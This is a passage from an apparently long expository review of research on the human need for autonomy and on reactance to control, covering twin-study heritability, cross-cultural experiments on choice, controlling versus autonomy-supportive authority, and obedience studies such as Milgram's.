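In *Etiology of basic psychological needs and their association with personality* (2022), Bratko, Butkovic and colleagues applied this reasoning to the three needs of self-determination theory. They gave questionnaires to 103 identical and 231 fraternal pairs of Croatian twins aged 15 to 22. Satisfaction of the need for autonomy correlated at 0.45 between identical twins and 0.23 between fraternal twins. The heritability is therefore 2 × (0.45 − 0.23) = 0.44, or 44 per cent. Shared surroundings account for 0.45 − 0.44 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. The remaining 55 per cent comes from experiences that twins don't share and from measurement error.

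Bratko and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model that allowed for shared environment. It gave nearly the same estimate for the heritability of autonomy, but plausible values ranged from 4 to 56 per cent. The estimates for competence and relatedness were 45 and 52 per cent.

The formula assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. Parents may treat identical twins more alike, which would make the trait look more heritable than it is. Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues (1988), in *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together*, reduced this problem by including 44 identical and 27 fraternal pairs who had grown up apart, usually from the first few months of life. They still estimated heritabilities of 39 to 58 per cent for 14 measures of personality. They also cite an earlier study in which identical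 twins whose parents treated them more alike, for example by dressing them the same, were not noticeably more similar in personality.

The most reactant people may also refuse to take part, which could distort the results. Only about 37 per cent of the Croatian twins returned their questionnaires. The Finnish parents, who belonged to a long-term study, had lower reactance scores than the people recruited through Facebook.

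### Feeling autonomous and wanting autonomy

Other estimates are similar to Bratko's. Two earlier studies, of Italian and American twins, put the heritability of autonomy as a part of well-being at about 40 per cent. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Relationship between Flow Proneness* (Mosing, Pedersen and colleagues, 2012) used a questionnaire to measure Swedish twins' locus of control, the degree to which people think their own actions determine what happens to them. For example, the twins said whether people's misfortunes come from their mistakes or partly from bad luck. The study had 3,375 complete pairs, many more than the Croatian one, and found a heritability of 30 per cent, about the same as two smaller studies before it.

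But these studies measured how autonomous or in control people feel, not how much they want to be. A survey of how well fed people are would not measure how hungry they get when they miss a meal. Someone with a strong desire for autonomy might even report feeling less autonomous than her twin in the same job, because she notices every restriction.

Feelings of autonomy may also depend on a person's general mood. In the Croatian study, anxious and easily upset twins reported much less autonomy. The genetic correlation between feeling autonomous and being anxious and easily upset was −0.65, so the two traits share about 42 per cent of their genetic influences (0.65 squared). Genes that make people worry could lower their autonomy scores without affecting their desire for autonomy.

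No published twin study seems to have measured trait reactance, with the Hong scale or otherwise, or to have used the Desirability of Control Scale. Junkins, Briley and Derringer (2025) estimated that agency was 44 per cent heritable in American twins, but they used the word to mean assertiveness and dominance. Wanting to lead others is different from disliking rules or orders, and a person may have one trait without the other.

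Studies of values come closer to measuring what people want. Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, asked 690 young Australian twins how much they resembled people with various goals. The values they measured included conformity and self-direction, part of which is liking to do things one's own way.

The Finnish paper cites evidence that reactant people tend to be less persistent and less cooperative. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* gives estimates for persistence and cooperativeness.

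| Trait | Twins | Correlation, identical | Correlation, fraternal | Estimated heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing self-direction | Australian | 0.29 | 0.22 | 15% |
| Valuing conformity | Australian | 0.44 | 0.00 | 38% |
| Persistence | Swedish | 0.56 | 0.11 | 52% |
| Cooperativeness | Swedish | 0.59 | 0.40 | 38% |

The estimate for self-direction is the most relevant here but one of the least certain, since the true figure could be anything from 0 to 42 per cent. The scale also mixes a liking for independence with a liking for new ideas. *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of twin studies of values, reports that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values in most studies, so values seem partly heritable. *Work Values* (Keller, Arvey and colleagues, 1992) compared what twins raised apart wanted from a job, including autonomy, but included only 43 pairs.

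The simple formula fails for the conformity figures in the table, where it gives a heritability of 2 × (0.44 − 0.00), or 88 per cent. Under the simple model, identical twins would then have a correlation of at least 0.88, but theirs is only 0.44. Fraternal twins may have seemed unusually different by chance, or the trait may depend on particular combinations of genes, which fraternal twins rarely share in full. Researchers therefore fit models that keep the estimate within possible limits.

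### Defiant children

The closest behavioural evidence comes from children who resist adults. Psychiatrists diagnose oppositional defiant disorder in children who persistently argue, refuse to follow rules and lose their temper. Twin studies have commonly estimated the heritability of such behaviour at about 50%, although estimates vary with the children's age and who rates them.

Like toddlers' tantrums, oppositional behaviour may have little to do with wanting to choose. In 2012 Argyris Stringaris and colleagues reported that in adolescent twins, irritability shared more genetic influences with depression, while headstrong behaviour shared more with delinquency. Losing one's temper and refusing to obey may therefore be partly separate tendencies. Headstrong behaviour is closer to reactance, but its link with delinquency suggests that it involves more than a wish for autonomy.

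### Why heritability can't settle the question

A twin study could find that trait reactance was 50 per cent heritable or not heritable at all, and neither result would show whether reactance was innate or learned.

Heritability measures only differences between people, so it can't show whether a trait they all share is innate. For example, genes direct the growth of legs, but the number of legs a person has is hardly heritable, because nearly everyone is born with two and most people who have fewer lost one through accident or illness. If everyone had an equally strong innate drive for autonomy, only their experiences would make some people more reactant than others, and the heritability of reactance would be zero.

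Bratko and colleagues argue that their results support the view that the basic needs are human universals. But the results concern differences in how well people's needs are satisfied, so they are equally compatible with a universal need for autonomy and with one that only some people have.

Learned things can also be heritable. Schermer and colleagues cite a study of twins raised together and apart in which religious values were 52 per cent heritable, although people have to learn a religion.

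Temperament can make a learned behavior heritable by affecting what a child learns. For example, a toddler who is quick to anger might scream when her father takes away her spoon until she gets it back, and so learn that insisting works. A placid toddler might let her father feed her and not learn this. The angry child's identical twin would probably scream and learn it too, even in another home, but a fraternal twin might not. A twin study would then find that insisting on one's own way was heritable, although both identical twins had learned to do it.

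Genes can also affect what people learn by leading them to seek particular surroundings. A teenager who dislikes sitting still may choose friends who skip school and come to expect the freedoms those friends have. Bratko and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary twin method does not separate these indirect effects from more direct effects of genes.

Heritability can also change with people's circumstances. In *Higher Perceived Life Control Decreases Genetic Variance in Physical Health* (Johnson and Krueger, 2005), a study of 719 pairs of American twins, genetic variation in body mass index and the number of chronic illnesses was smaller among people who felt more in control of their lives. Similarly, genes might matter less to defiance in a school so strict that hardly any pupil dares to object. If the school relaxed its rules, the more irritable pupils might start to argue, which would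 make defiance more heritable without any change in the pupils' genes.

A twin study of trait reactance could still be useful if it also measured anger and agreeableness. If the same genes accounted for all three, the reactance scale might mostly measure how irritable and uncooperative people are. If some genetic influence were specific to reactance, researchers would have a reason to look for a separate disposition to resist control. They would still have to find out whether those genes affect the dislike of restriction directly or make people more likely to learn that resistance works.

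## Comparisons across cultures

Researchers can look for societies where people don't seem to have a drive for autonomy. Twin studies can't show whether everyone has one. Since 1991, when Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama published an influential theory of culture and the self, psychologists have argued about whether the drive is universal.

According to Markus and Kitayama, people in Western countries tend to have an independent self, which means they think of themselves as separate individuals and want to express their own qualities and stand out. People in East Asia and many other places tend to have an interdependent self, which means they think of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships and want to fit in. Hernandez and Iyengar (2001) applied this to motivation in *What Drives Whom*, proposing that people with independent selves work hardest at what they have chosen themselves,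 while people with interdependent selves work hardest at what their group wants.

People in different cultures may also understand choice differently. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, compared middle-class Indians and North Americans in six studies and found that the North Americans' choices followed their preferences more closely. *Indecision making* describes how Iyengar asked American and Japanese students in Kyoto to write down every choice they made in a day. The Americans included brushing their teeth and pressing the snooze button. The Japanese students lived much the same lives but did not count these as choices. Under Brehm's theory, people who see more of their daily actions as choices have more freedoms they could lose.

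Ryan, Deci and their colleague Valery Chirkov reply that critics who call autonomy a Western value confuse it with independence. By their definition, someone who willingly does what her family asks is acting autonomously, so the two sides are partly talking about different things. If people in some societies are happy to let others choose for them, that counts against a universal liking for choice but doesn't refute a universal need to act willingly.

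### Puzzles that mothers chose

The best-known evidence comes from two experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported in *Rethinking the value of choice* (1999). The first tested children in San Francisco's Japantown. Half were Anglo American, and half had Japanese or Chinese immigrant parents and spoke their parents' language at home. Some of the children chose one of six sets of anagrams to do. The experimenter told others which set to do, and told the rest that their mothers had chosen for them.

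In *The art of choosing*, Iyengar recalls that the Anglo American children solved two and a half times as many anagrams when they chose the set themselves as when Miss Smith or their mothers chose it. Some were embarrassed that anyone had consulted their mothers. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen, second best when they chose for themselves, and worst when Miss Smith chose.

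In the second experiment, fifth-graders played a computer game that taught mathematics. Some made trivial choices, such as which icon to use as their game piece. Others got the same icons but heard that either their classmates or third-graders at a rival school had picked them. The Anglo American children learned more and were more motivated when they chose for themselves than in either of the other conditions. The Asian American children did best with their classmates' choices, next best with their own, and worst with the rival school's.

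Hernandez and Iyengar take these results as support for Markus and Kitayama. On this view, an Asian American child sees her mother and classmates almost as part of herself, so their choices motivate her at least as much as her own would. Self-determination theorists think instead that the child accepts her mother's choice because she trusts her, and so still acts willingly. The two explanations fit the results equally well because Iyengar and Lepper did not measure how willingly the children worked.

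The children may also have wanted to please their mothers. Iyengar recalls that one Asian American girl tugged at Miss Smith's skirt and asked her to tell the girl's mother that she had done as she was told. A wish to please may go together with real interest more easily in some cultures, though Western psychologists often treat the two as opposites. In a later study by Lepper, Iyengar and Jennifer Corpus, children who wanted to please their teacher were slightly less interested in their work if white (a correlation of −0.14) and slightly more interested if of Chinese descent (0.15). According to PsyPost's *How Asian American tiger mothers motivate their children*, even remembering their mothers' nagging could motivate Asian Americans, especially when something reminded them how connected they were to their mothers.

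The Asian American children did better when they chose for themselves than when Miss Smith or the rival school chose, so the results do not show that they were indifferent to choice. But the children choosing at the rival school were third-graders, and a fifth-grader might resent their picking her icon mainly because it was humiliating.

### The same question in Hong Kong

Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice*, ran similar experiments with Chinese fifth-graders in Hong Kong. In one, 58 children did a word-search puzzle about people, animals or places. One class chose their puzzles. The experimenters told the other class that their mothers had chosen for them by telephone. Nobody had called the mothers, and the experimenters gave this class the puzzles the first class had picked. Another experiment, with 48 children, used teachers instead of mothers.

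| Adult who supposedly chose | Interest, own choice | Interest, adult's choice | Words found, own choice | Words found, adult's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 5.00 | 4.32 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| Teacher | 4.96 | 4.00 | 16.7 | 12.8 |

Interest is measured on a scale from 1 to 6. These children did better when they chose for themselves, whereas Iyengar and Lepper found that Asian American children did better when their mothers chose for them.

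Closeness explains part of the difference. Children who felt especially close to their mother or teacher were about equally interested in the puzzle no matter who chose it, while those who felt less close preferred their own choice. However, closeness did not reliably change how many words they found. Even children who were happy with their mother's choice seem to have done better when they chose for themselves.

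Bao and Lam may have made choice seem more important than it usually is. They told the children whose mothers had supposedly chosen their puzzles that other pupils had picked their own, so these children knew they were missing out. They also assigned whole classes to conditions rather than individual children, and one class may have been keener on puzzles that day. They did not test Western children, so the effect of closeness may have nothing to do with being Chinese.

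Bao and Lam also tried to measure autonomy separately from choice. They asked 99 pupils why they did their schoolwork and combined the answers into an index. They doubled the score for enjoyment, added the score for finding the work important, subtracted the score for wanting to look clever, and subtracted twice the score for working because the teacher was watching. Pupils with higher totals said they tried harder in class, whether or not they felt close to their teacher.

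Bao and Lam conclude that choice matters to Chinese children only in some relationships, but autonomy matters in all of them. The evidence for the claim about autonomy is weak because the index gives the most weight to enjoyment. Markus and Kitayama's supporters could accept that Chinese children try harder when they enjoy the work without believing in a universal need for autonomy.

### Comparing questionnaires across languages

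Self-determination theorists have also surveyed adults in many countries. In a 2003 study, Chirkov, Ryan and two colleagues asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various customs, some individualist and some collectivist. One person might look after his elderly parents because he believes in it, and another because his neighbours would criticise him if he didn't. In all four countries, people who followed customs for reasons they endorsed reported greater well-being, even when the customs put the group first.

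In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues published a survey of 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. People whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were satisfied reported greater well-being in every country. The link was about as strong among people who said they had little desire for more autonomy. This fits self-determination theory's claim that people can need autonomy without wanting it, but it also means the survey is not evidence of a drive.

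Surveys like these are useful only if the questions mean the same thing in every language. A small change in wording spoiled an item in the Finnish version of Hong's reactance scale, and translating "autonomy" into Chinese or Spanish carries the same risk. Researchers usually have one person translate the questions and another translate them back, which catches obvious errors but not differences in how people use a scale. A modest person may tick 4 out of 5 where a boastful one would tick 5, although they feel the same.

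These differences matter more for comparing countries' average scores than for comparing correlations. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high can still show that people buy more ice cream on hot days, but comparing its readings with those from another city's thermometer could give the wrong answer about which city is warmer. Chen and colleagues could compare the link between autonomy and well-being across countries if the questions worked in roughly the same way in each, and their statistical tests suggested that they did. To show that Belgians feel more autonomous than Peruvians, they would need to know that people in both countries used the scale identically.

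*Variations in Need Supports in Education* (Ryan, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several meta-analyses that cover far more people. Two of them found that people with more autonomy had greater well-being in all the cultures they covered. One found this link slightly stronger in East Asia than in North America or northern Europe, the reverse of what Markus and Kitayama's theory would suggest. The other, which used different measures of autonomy, found it stronger in individualist countries.

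Ryan and colleagues call their position "universality without uniformity". They expect autonomy's benefits to vary in size and people to find autonomy in different ways, but they think it very unlikely that anyone suffers from having their needs supported. In a study of families in Ghana and the United States, for example, children in both countries were more interested in school if their parents tried to see things from their point of view. But letting children make their own decisions was associated with better results only in the United States.

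People also disagree about what counts as control. Chinese teenagers found it less controlling than Belgian teenagers did for parents to make them feel guilty about schoolwork, but the Chinese teenagers still thought better of parents who supported their autonomy. So the surveys support a fairly general benefit from acting willingly, but they much less clearly support a general benefit from having choices.

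### Whose freedom people defend

Self-determination surveys don't measure reactance, because they ask about people's lives in general and don't take anything away. In 2005 Alana Snibbe and Hazel Markus tested how Americans of different social classes react to losing a choice. People picked a pen, but the experimenter told some of them they couldn't have it and gave them another. Those with a university degree liked the replacement less than the pen they had picked. Those who had only finished high school liked both about equally.

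If so, reactance to losing small choices may be partly a middle-class habit even within the United States. One possible reason is that people with less money and less authority at work often don't get what they pick, so they don't expect to. They may react just as strongly when someone takes away a freedom they do expect, such as choosing how to spend a day off.

In 2009 Eva Jonas and colleagues compared threats to individual and collective freedom. A university threatens an individual freedom if it bans one student from its library, and a collective freedom if it bans her whole department. They found that people from individualist backgrounds were more sensitive to threats to individual freedom, and people from collectivist backgrounds to threats to collective freedom.

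People can also feel reactance on someone else's behalf. In studies that Sandra Sittenthaler, Eva Traut-Mattausch and Jonas published in 2015, people with a more independent self reacted more strongly to imagining a restriction on themselves than to seeing one imposed on another person. People with a more interdependent self reacted strongly to restrictions on others only if those others belonged to their own group.

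Here, as in the results with the anagrams and icons, people with interdependent selves seem to treat members of their group partly as they treat themselves. They accept the group's choices and resent restrictions on its members. But anger on behalf of a friend may come from loyalty rather than concern about freedom. The same person might be just as angry if someone insulted or overcharged her friend. To distinguish loyalty from concern about freedom, researchers would have to compare reactions to a friend's loss of freedom with reactions to another kind of harm that people consider equally bad.

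### Preferences for choice in nine countries

*A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) measured whether people prefer to choose even when choosing brings no better outcome, as Freundt had earlier done with lotteries. Most cross-cultural studies measure what people say about autonomy or how hard they work. In large samples of the general population in nine countries, the preference was widespread, but its strength varied greatly between countries.

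Markus and Kitayama's theory suggests that the desire for autonomy should be strongest in individualist countries, but Freundt and Herz found no such pattern. The differences between countries seemed instead to go with power distance, the degree to which people in a country accept that some have much more power than others. These differences also predicted how far companies in each country let lower-level managers make decisions. Attitudes to hierarchy may therefore matter more than whether people think of themselves as separate individuals.

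Nine countries are too few to be sure how individualism or power distance relates to the preference for choosing. A correlation across nine countries has to reach about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a moderate link with individualism could easily go unnoticed. A single unusual country could also create a link with power distance. Within countries, people who put more value on self-reliance and personal identity had a stronger preference for choosing.

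The direction of causation is also uncertain. People who like to decide for themselves may reject steep hierarchies, or people who grow up under a strict hierarchy may learn that wanting to decide only gets them into trouble.

### A hospital nobody would choose

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared the health insurance plans of two imaginary men who both needed a few days in hospital after minor surgery. Each plan offered one to three hospitals, each rated for staff and comfort.

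For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which plan gave more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better overall. Ferreira and colleagues looked for cases where a participant thought one plan gave more freedom, but its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. Participants who still called the freer plan better seemed to value freedom for its own sake.

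Participants did this in 48 per cent of such cases, and 85 per cent of those who faced at least one such case did it at least once. After adjustment for differences such as age and education, the average number of times ranged only from 2.9 in France to 4.0 in Turkey. Japan and China fell within this range, so people there did not seem to value freedom much less than people in the West.

The survey is weaker evidence of a desire for choice than these figures suggest. In one comparison, both plans included the same two good hospitals, and one plan also included a terrible hospital, rated 20 per cent for staff and 30 per cent for comfort. Only 25 per cent of participants preferred the larger plan, while 28 per cent preferred the smaller one and the rest saw no difference. By Ferreira and colleagues' definition, about 1,660 people valued freedom for its own sake in this comparison. Yet only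 about 1,200 preferred the larger plan, so at least 450 of the 1,660 must have thought the smaller plan gave more freedom. They may have been careless, or they may think people are freer when nobody can send them to a terrible hospital.

The participants also answered the question about freedom before they judged the plans overall, which may have made freedom seem more important, as Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge. A larger plan cost the participants nothing, since they were judging other people's insurance. The survey shows that many people in very different countries think freedom of choice is good for others to have, but not that they would give anything up for it themselves, as people in the lottery experiments did.

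### Foragers who won't take orders

Nearly everyone in these studies lived in a modern state, and many had probably seen American films and advertisements. Anthropologists have studied people with much less contact with Western institutions, including foragers, who live by hunting and gathering. If personal autonomy were an invention of Western philosophy or consumer culture, these people should care little about it.

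Many foraging societies strongly value individual autonomy, as Peter Gardner argued in 1991. Richard Lee, who studied the !Kung of southern Africa from the 1960s, asked one man whether his people had headmen. The man answered that they did, and that "each one of us is headman over himself". James Woodburn found that the Hadza of Tanzania moved between camps as they liked, and that nobody could order another adult to hunt or to stay. Kirk and Karen Endicott reported that the Batek of Malaysia rarely told one another what to do, and that parents seldom forced children to obey.

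A Hadza hunter who kills a large animal can't keep the meat for himself, because everyone in the camp expects a share. The Batek also share food as a matter of course. People in both groups depend on their neighbours far more than most Americans do. They are not individualists in the usual sense, yet they object to being bossed about. This supports Chirkov and Ryan's claim that autonomy and independence are different things.

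But not all foragers live like this. On the northwest coast of North America, people who lived largely on salmon had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. Woodburn thought the way people get their food explains much of the difference. The Hadza usually eat what they find within a day or so, and they own little that they can't carry, so anyone who dislikes an order can walk to another camp. People who depend on stored fish and fixed fishing sites can't leave so easily. (Some anthropologists add that foragers actively join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them.)

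A respect for autonomy may therefore come from circumstances in which giving orders doesn't work. Children in these camps also see adults refuse orders every day, and could learn to do the same. On the other hand, the northwest coast is poor evidence that some people don't mind being controlled. The customs of a society with slaves reflect what the nobles could enforce, and the slaves may have wanted something different.

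### Why strangers' choices are unwelcome

No study reviewed here found a society whose members accept restriction in every part of life without minding. Societies differ more in which decisions people consider their own and whom they trust to make the others. Asian American children may gladly do a puzzle their mother picked, and American students may insist on choosing their own, but neither group did its best when a stranger chose.

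People everywhere could have learned this preference. A stranger usually knows less than a child or her mother about what the child likes, and cares less whether she gets it. Children in any country would do well to be wary of strangers' choices, but how far they accept their mothers' choices could depend on what their families and friends teach them.

Experimenters could test whether children do worse when a stranger chooses for them only because they have learned to expect bad choices from strangers. They could give children in several countries identical game pieces, so that the stranger could not choose badly, and tell some that a stranger had picked theirs and others that it had come from a shuffled box. If the expectation of bad choices were the only cause, both groups should play equally well. If the children with the stranger's piece did worse in every country, the difference would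 need another explanation.

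## How people respond to controlling and to supportive authority

People care about both who makes decisions for them and how that person does it. Parents, teachers and managers can't avoid giving instructions, but self-determination theorists think people mostly resist pressure, not instructions as such. They call the alternative to pressure autonomy support, which means giving reasons, acknowledging feelings and offering choices instead of relying on threats and surveillance.

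### The same rule in two styles

| Situation | Controlling | Autonomy-supportive |
|---|---|---|
| A 13-year-old is on her phone in bed | "Hand it over. I'm ashamed that I have to tell you again." | "I know your friends are still online, but you were exhausted this morning, so phones stay in the kitchen overnight. Will you bring it down at nine or half past?" |
| A pupil won't warm up before a game | "You must run like everyone else, or you'll lose marks." | "I know it's dull. It gets your muscles ready for sprinting. You can jog or skip." |
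| A technician hasn't filled in the safety log | "You should have done this. From now on I'll check your log every evening." | "I can see it takes up your time. We need it because nobody noticed the last leak for a week. How could we make it quicker?" |

The rule is the same in both styles, so the phone still spends the night in the kitchen and the technician still has to fill in the log. Reeve and Cheon (2021), in *Autonomy-supportive teaching*, stress that understanding students doesn't mean giving in to them. Supportive teachers build on students' interests and find out what they think, for example by collecting comments on slips of paper at the end of a lesson. When a task is boring, they explain why it is useful, accept complaints and wait patiently.

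The supportive adults in the table are also nicer, so people who respond better to them may care about kindness or respect rather than autonomy. Most studies compare the two styles as a whole and don't test their elements separately.

### Workers who gave less when the employer set a minimum

Economists have studied the effects of control while keeping tone the same. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) describes a game between employers and workers. Each worker had 120 points and could give the employer as many as she liked, and the employer received two points for each one she gave. Before the worker decided, the employer could either require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game, or set no minimum.

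Most workers gave less when the employer set a minimum, although an employer who expects workers to be selfish should always set one. When the minimum was 10 points, workers gave 17.5 on average, compared with 23.0 when the employer left them free. Employers earned more by not setting a minimum of 5 or 10, but a minimum of 20 made no significant difference to their earnings. Most of the workers who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

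In another version, the experimenters rather than the employer set the minimum of 10. Workers then gave considerably more than those whose employer had imposed the same minimum. Workers seem to have minded the employer's distrust more than having fewer options, much like the students in the brain-imaging study by Rudorf and colleagues. Brehm's theory could also explain this result, because the workers whose minimum was set by the experimenters never had reason to believe they could give less than 10, so they had no freedom to lose.

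Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. Many workers again gave less when the employer set a minimum, but this loss was usually smaller than what employers gained by forcing selfish workers to give something.

Yet when the same people filled in a questionnaire about imaginary workplaces, their answers were similar to those in the original study. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues therefore ran the game with 228 more people, who got a flat fee whatever they did. This time, the harm from control clearly outweighed the benefit. People may imagine they would be more generous when trusted, or more defiant when controlled, than they really are. This is a reason to be cautious about the many studies that ask people how they would react to an order.

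Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, also found that employers gained from control. Workers chose an effort from 1 to 10, and employers could set a minimum of 2 or 3. Raising effort from 1 to 3 cost the worker only 3 points and earned the employer 28. On average, workers put in more effort when the minimum was higher, and employers earned the most by setting it at 3.

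Control worked better online than in a laboratory, where participants saw one another before the game. The economist Bruno Frey had predicted something similar, arguing that control does more harm in close relationships because people in them are more willing to work hard without it. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer describe an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which closer monitoring reduced effort only among pairs who knew each other's identity and had talked face to face. But in an experiment by Masella and colleagues, control was about equally effective whether or not the employer and worker belonged to the same artificial group.

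Frey's idea seems to conflict with the finding that Asian American children worked hardest on puzzles they thought their mothers had chosen. The difference may be that a mother who picks a puzzle has presumably thought about what her child would like, while an employer who sets a minimum seems to expect the worker to slack off.

In a field experiment that Daniel Nagin and colleagues reported in 2002, a telephone fundraising company secretly varied how many of its employees' false claims it caught. A substantial minority cheated more when the company seemed to be checking less, especially those who thought it treated them badly. The others did not, so a company can lose money by trusting all its employees even if most of them wouldn't take advantage.

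### Training teachers

The best evidence that a supportive style benefits people comes from experiments that train some teachers and not others. Reeve and Cheon reviewed 51 training programmes, 38 of which assigned teachers at random. They concluded that teachers can learn the style and that their students benefit in many ways.

In *Bystanders tend to defend victims in a supportive classroom climate*, Cheon, Reeve and colleagues (2025) studied 38 physical education teachers, each from a different school in Seoul. Half, chosen at random, attended a workshop just before the school year began. The teachers' 1,084 students answered questionnaires three times during the year. The trained teachers' classes became more supportive, and students in more supportive classes became more likely to defend victims of bullying and less likely to join in or look away. According to Howard and colleagues, bullying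 also decreased in similar trials.

Because the training was assigned at random, the results can't be due to kinder teachers or easier classes. But the workshop may have improved teachers' relationships with students in ways that had little to do with autonomy. The trial also measured how students treated one another, not whether they resisted the teacher. Students reported their own behaviour, so those who liked their teacher may have described themselves more favourably.

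To avoid this last problem, Cheon and colleagues had 11 teachers rate 629 students in a second study. The teachers rated students who found them controlling as contributing slightly more to conflict in class. But this study didn't assign teaching styles, and a teacher may give more orders to students who cause trouble.

*Effects of an intervention with teachers in the physical education context* (Sánchez-Oliva, Pulido-González and colleagues, 2017), by a separate team in Spain, compared the students of 10 trained teachers with those of 11 untrained ones. The trained teachers' students became more willing to take part for their own reasons, as the theory predicts. But they also gave more controlled reasons, such as guilt or pressure, which supportive teaching should reduce. Perhaps students who come to value exercise also feel guiltier about avoiding it.

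### Messages about keeping apart

*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) tested supportive and controlling messages on 25,718 people in 89 countries. One group read an article that acknowledged how hard it was to keep apart, explained why it slowed the virus and gave readers a sense of choice about how to do it. A second group read comparable information combined with shame, pressure and words such as "must", and a third group read nothing.

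Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how defiant the recommendations made them feel, for example whether they wanted to do the opposite. The average was 2.54 after the supportive article and 2.79 after the controlling one. This is a small difference. A reader of the controlling article would feel more defiant than a reader of the supportive one about 54 times in 100.

People who had read nothing also averaged 2.79, so overall the results showed no sign that the controlling article provoked defiance. This comparison is less reliable, however, because readers rated the recommendations in their article, while those who had read nothing rated social distancing recommendations in general.

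The articles did not meaningfully change what people planned to do. All three groups intended to avoid places such as restaurants and gyms for about 17.5 of the next 24 weeks. People who already valued social distancing planned to do more of it, but that correlation doesn't show that a better message would have changed anyone's plans.

The experiment may have come too late to have much effect, because participants had already heard many messages about the virus and most were already social distancing. Among the 1,981 who took part within about a month of new restrictions in their country, those who read the controlling article were 0.74 points more defiant than those who read the supportive one, and 0.42 points more than those who read nothing. Restrictions may provoke more resistance while they are new, although these people may also have differed from the rest in other respects, such as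 where they lived. Even in this group, the articles did not affect people's intentions.

### Controlling parents or difficult children

Most research on parents and managers is correlational. In 2016 Ariana Vasquez and colleagues combined 36 studies and found that children whose parents supported their autonomy tended to have better psychological health and more motivation for school, and to do somewhat better academically. A newer meta-analysis by Emma Bradshaw and colleagues, as described by Ryan and colleagues, found that supportive parenting was associated with greater well-being across cultures, and controlling parenting with more distress.

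Studies of schools and workplaces show similar patterns. In a meta-analysis of 637 samples of students from 56 countries, those with supportive teachers learned more and behaved better. In 2018, Gavin Slemp and colleagues combined 72 studies of managers and found that employees with supportive managers were more engaged and less distressed, and more often worked for reasons of their own. But these employees were no less likely to work out of guilt or pressure.

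In a 2015 study by Stijn Van Petegem and colleagues, teenagers who described their parents as controlling were more inclined to do the opposite of what their parents wanted, and had more emotional and behavioural problems. The researchers also had teenagers imagine a parent making a request in a controlling or a supportive style, and the controlling style provoked more defiance. This shows that the style can matter, but the employer game suggests that people's imagined reactions to control may be stronger than their real ones.

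The correlations could also arise because difficult children make their parents more controlling. In 1986 Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney tested this by having mothers interact with other people's sons as well as their own. Mothers gave more orders to boys with serious behaviour problems and were more negative towards them, whether or not their own sons had such problems.

Shared temperament is another possible cause. A father with a short temper may shout at his daughter and also pass on genes that make her irritable, so that she would defy even a patient parent. Adoption studies help because adoptive parents and their children don't share these genes. In 1996 Xiaojia Ge and colleagues reported that adopted children whose biological parents had a history of antisocial behaviour or drug problems tended to receive harsher discipline from their adoptive parents. The children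 had probably inherited tendencies that provoked the harsher discipline.

Parents' behaviour can still matter under these alternatives, since a defiant child and a controlling parent can each make the other worse. At work, managers probably give more freedom to employees who are already enthusiastic and reliable. A teenager who resents her parents may also describe a reasonable rule as controlling. This is a particular problem when the same person reports both the control and the defiance, as often happens in these studies.

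### "But you are free to refuse"

If people resist pressure because it threatens their freedom, reminding them of that freedom should make them more cooperative. In 2000 Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual tested this by asking passers-by in France for bus fare. Of those who heard the plain request, 10 per cent gave money, compared with 47.5 per cent when the request ended with a reminder that they were free to accept or refuse.

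Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that this technique generally increased compliance, but had less effect when people did not have to decide immediately. Guéguen and Pascual ran many of these studies themselves, and in 2019 a journal retracted one of Guéguen's papers on another subject because of poor methods and statistical errors. But not all the evidence for the technique comes from them. Also in 2019, Sally Farley and colleagues in the United States reported two field experiments in which it increased compliance.

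It isn't clear that reminding people they are free to refuse works by reducing reactance. The reminder also makes the request more polite, and it may make refusing more embarrassing. A passer-by who feels pressured can tell himself that he is refusing because the person asking is pushy, but if that person has just said he's free to refuse, he has to admit that he doesn't want to help. These requests also come from strangers with no authority, and employees may not believe a manager who says they are free to refuse unpaid overtime.

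### Obeying someone who seems to have the right to give orders

People often obey even unpleasant orders. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, a scientist told each of 40 men to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The men weren't told that the shocks were fake, and 26 of them continued to the highest level, marked 450 volts. If everyone strongly disliked taking orders, we might expect more of the men to have refused to continue.

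The orders came from a scientist the participants had agreed to help, in a laboratory at Yale University. In a later version, the scientist left the room and a man who appeared to be another volunteer suggested raising the voltage after each mistake. Only 4 of 20 participants continued to the maximum voltage. So people were much more willing to follow similar instructions from someone who seemed entitled to give them.

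People can obey unwillingly. Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and argued. When they hesitated, the scientist used up to four prompts, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, no participant continued after hearing the fourth prompt.

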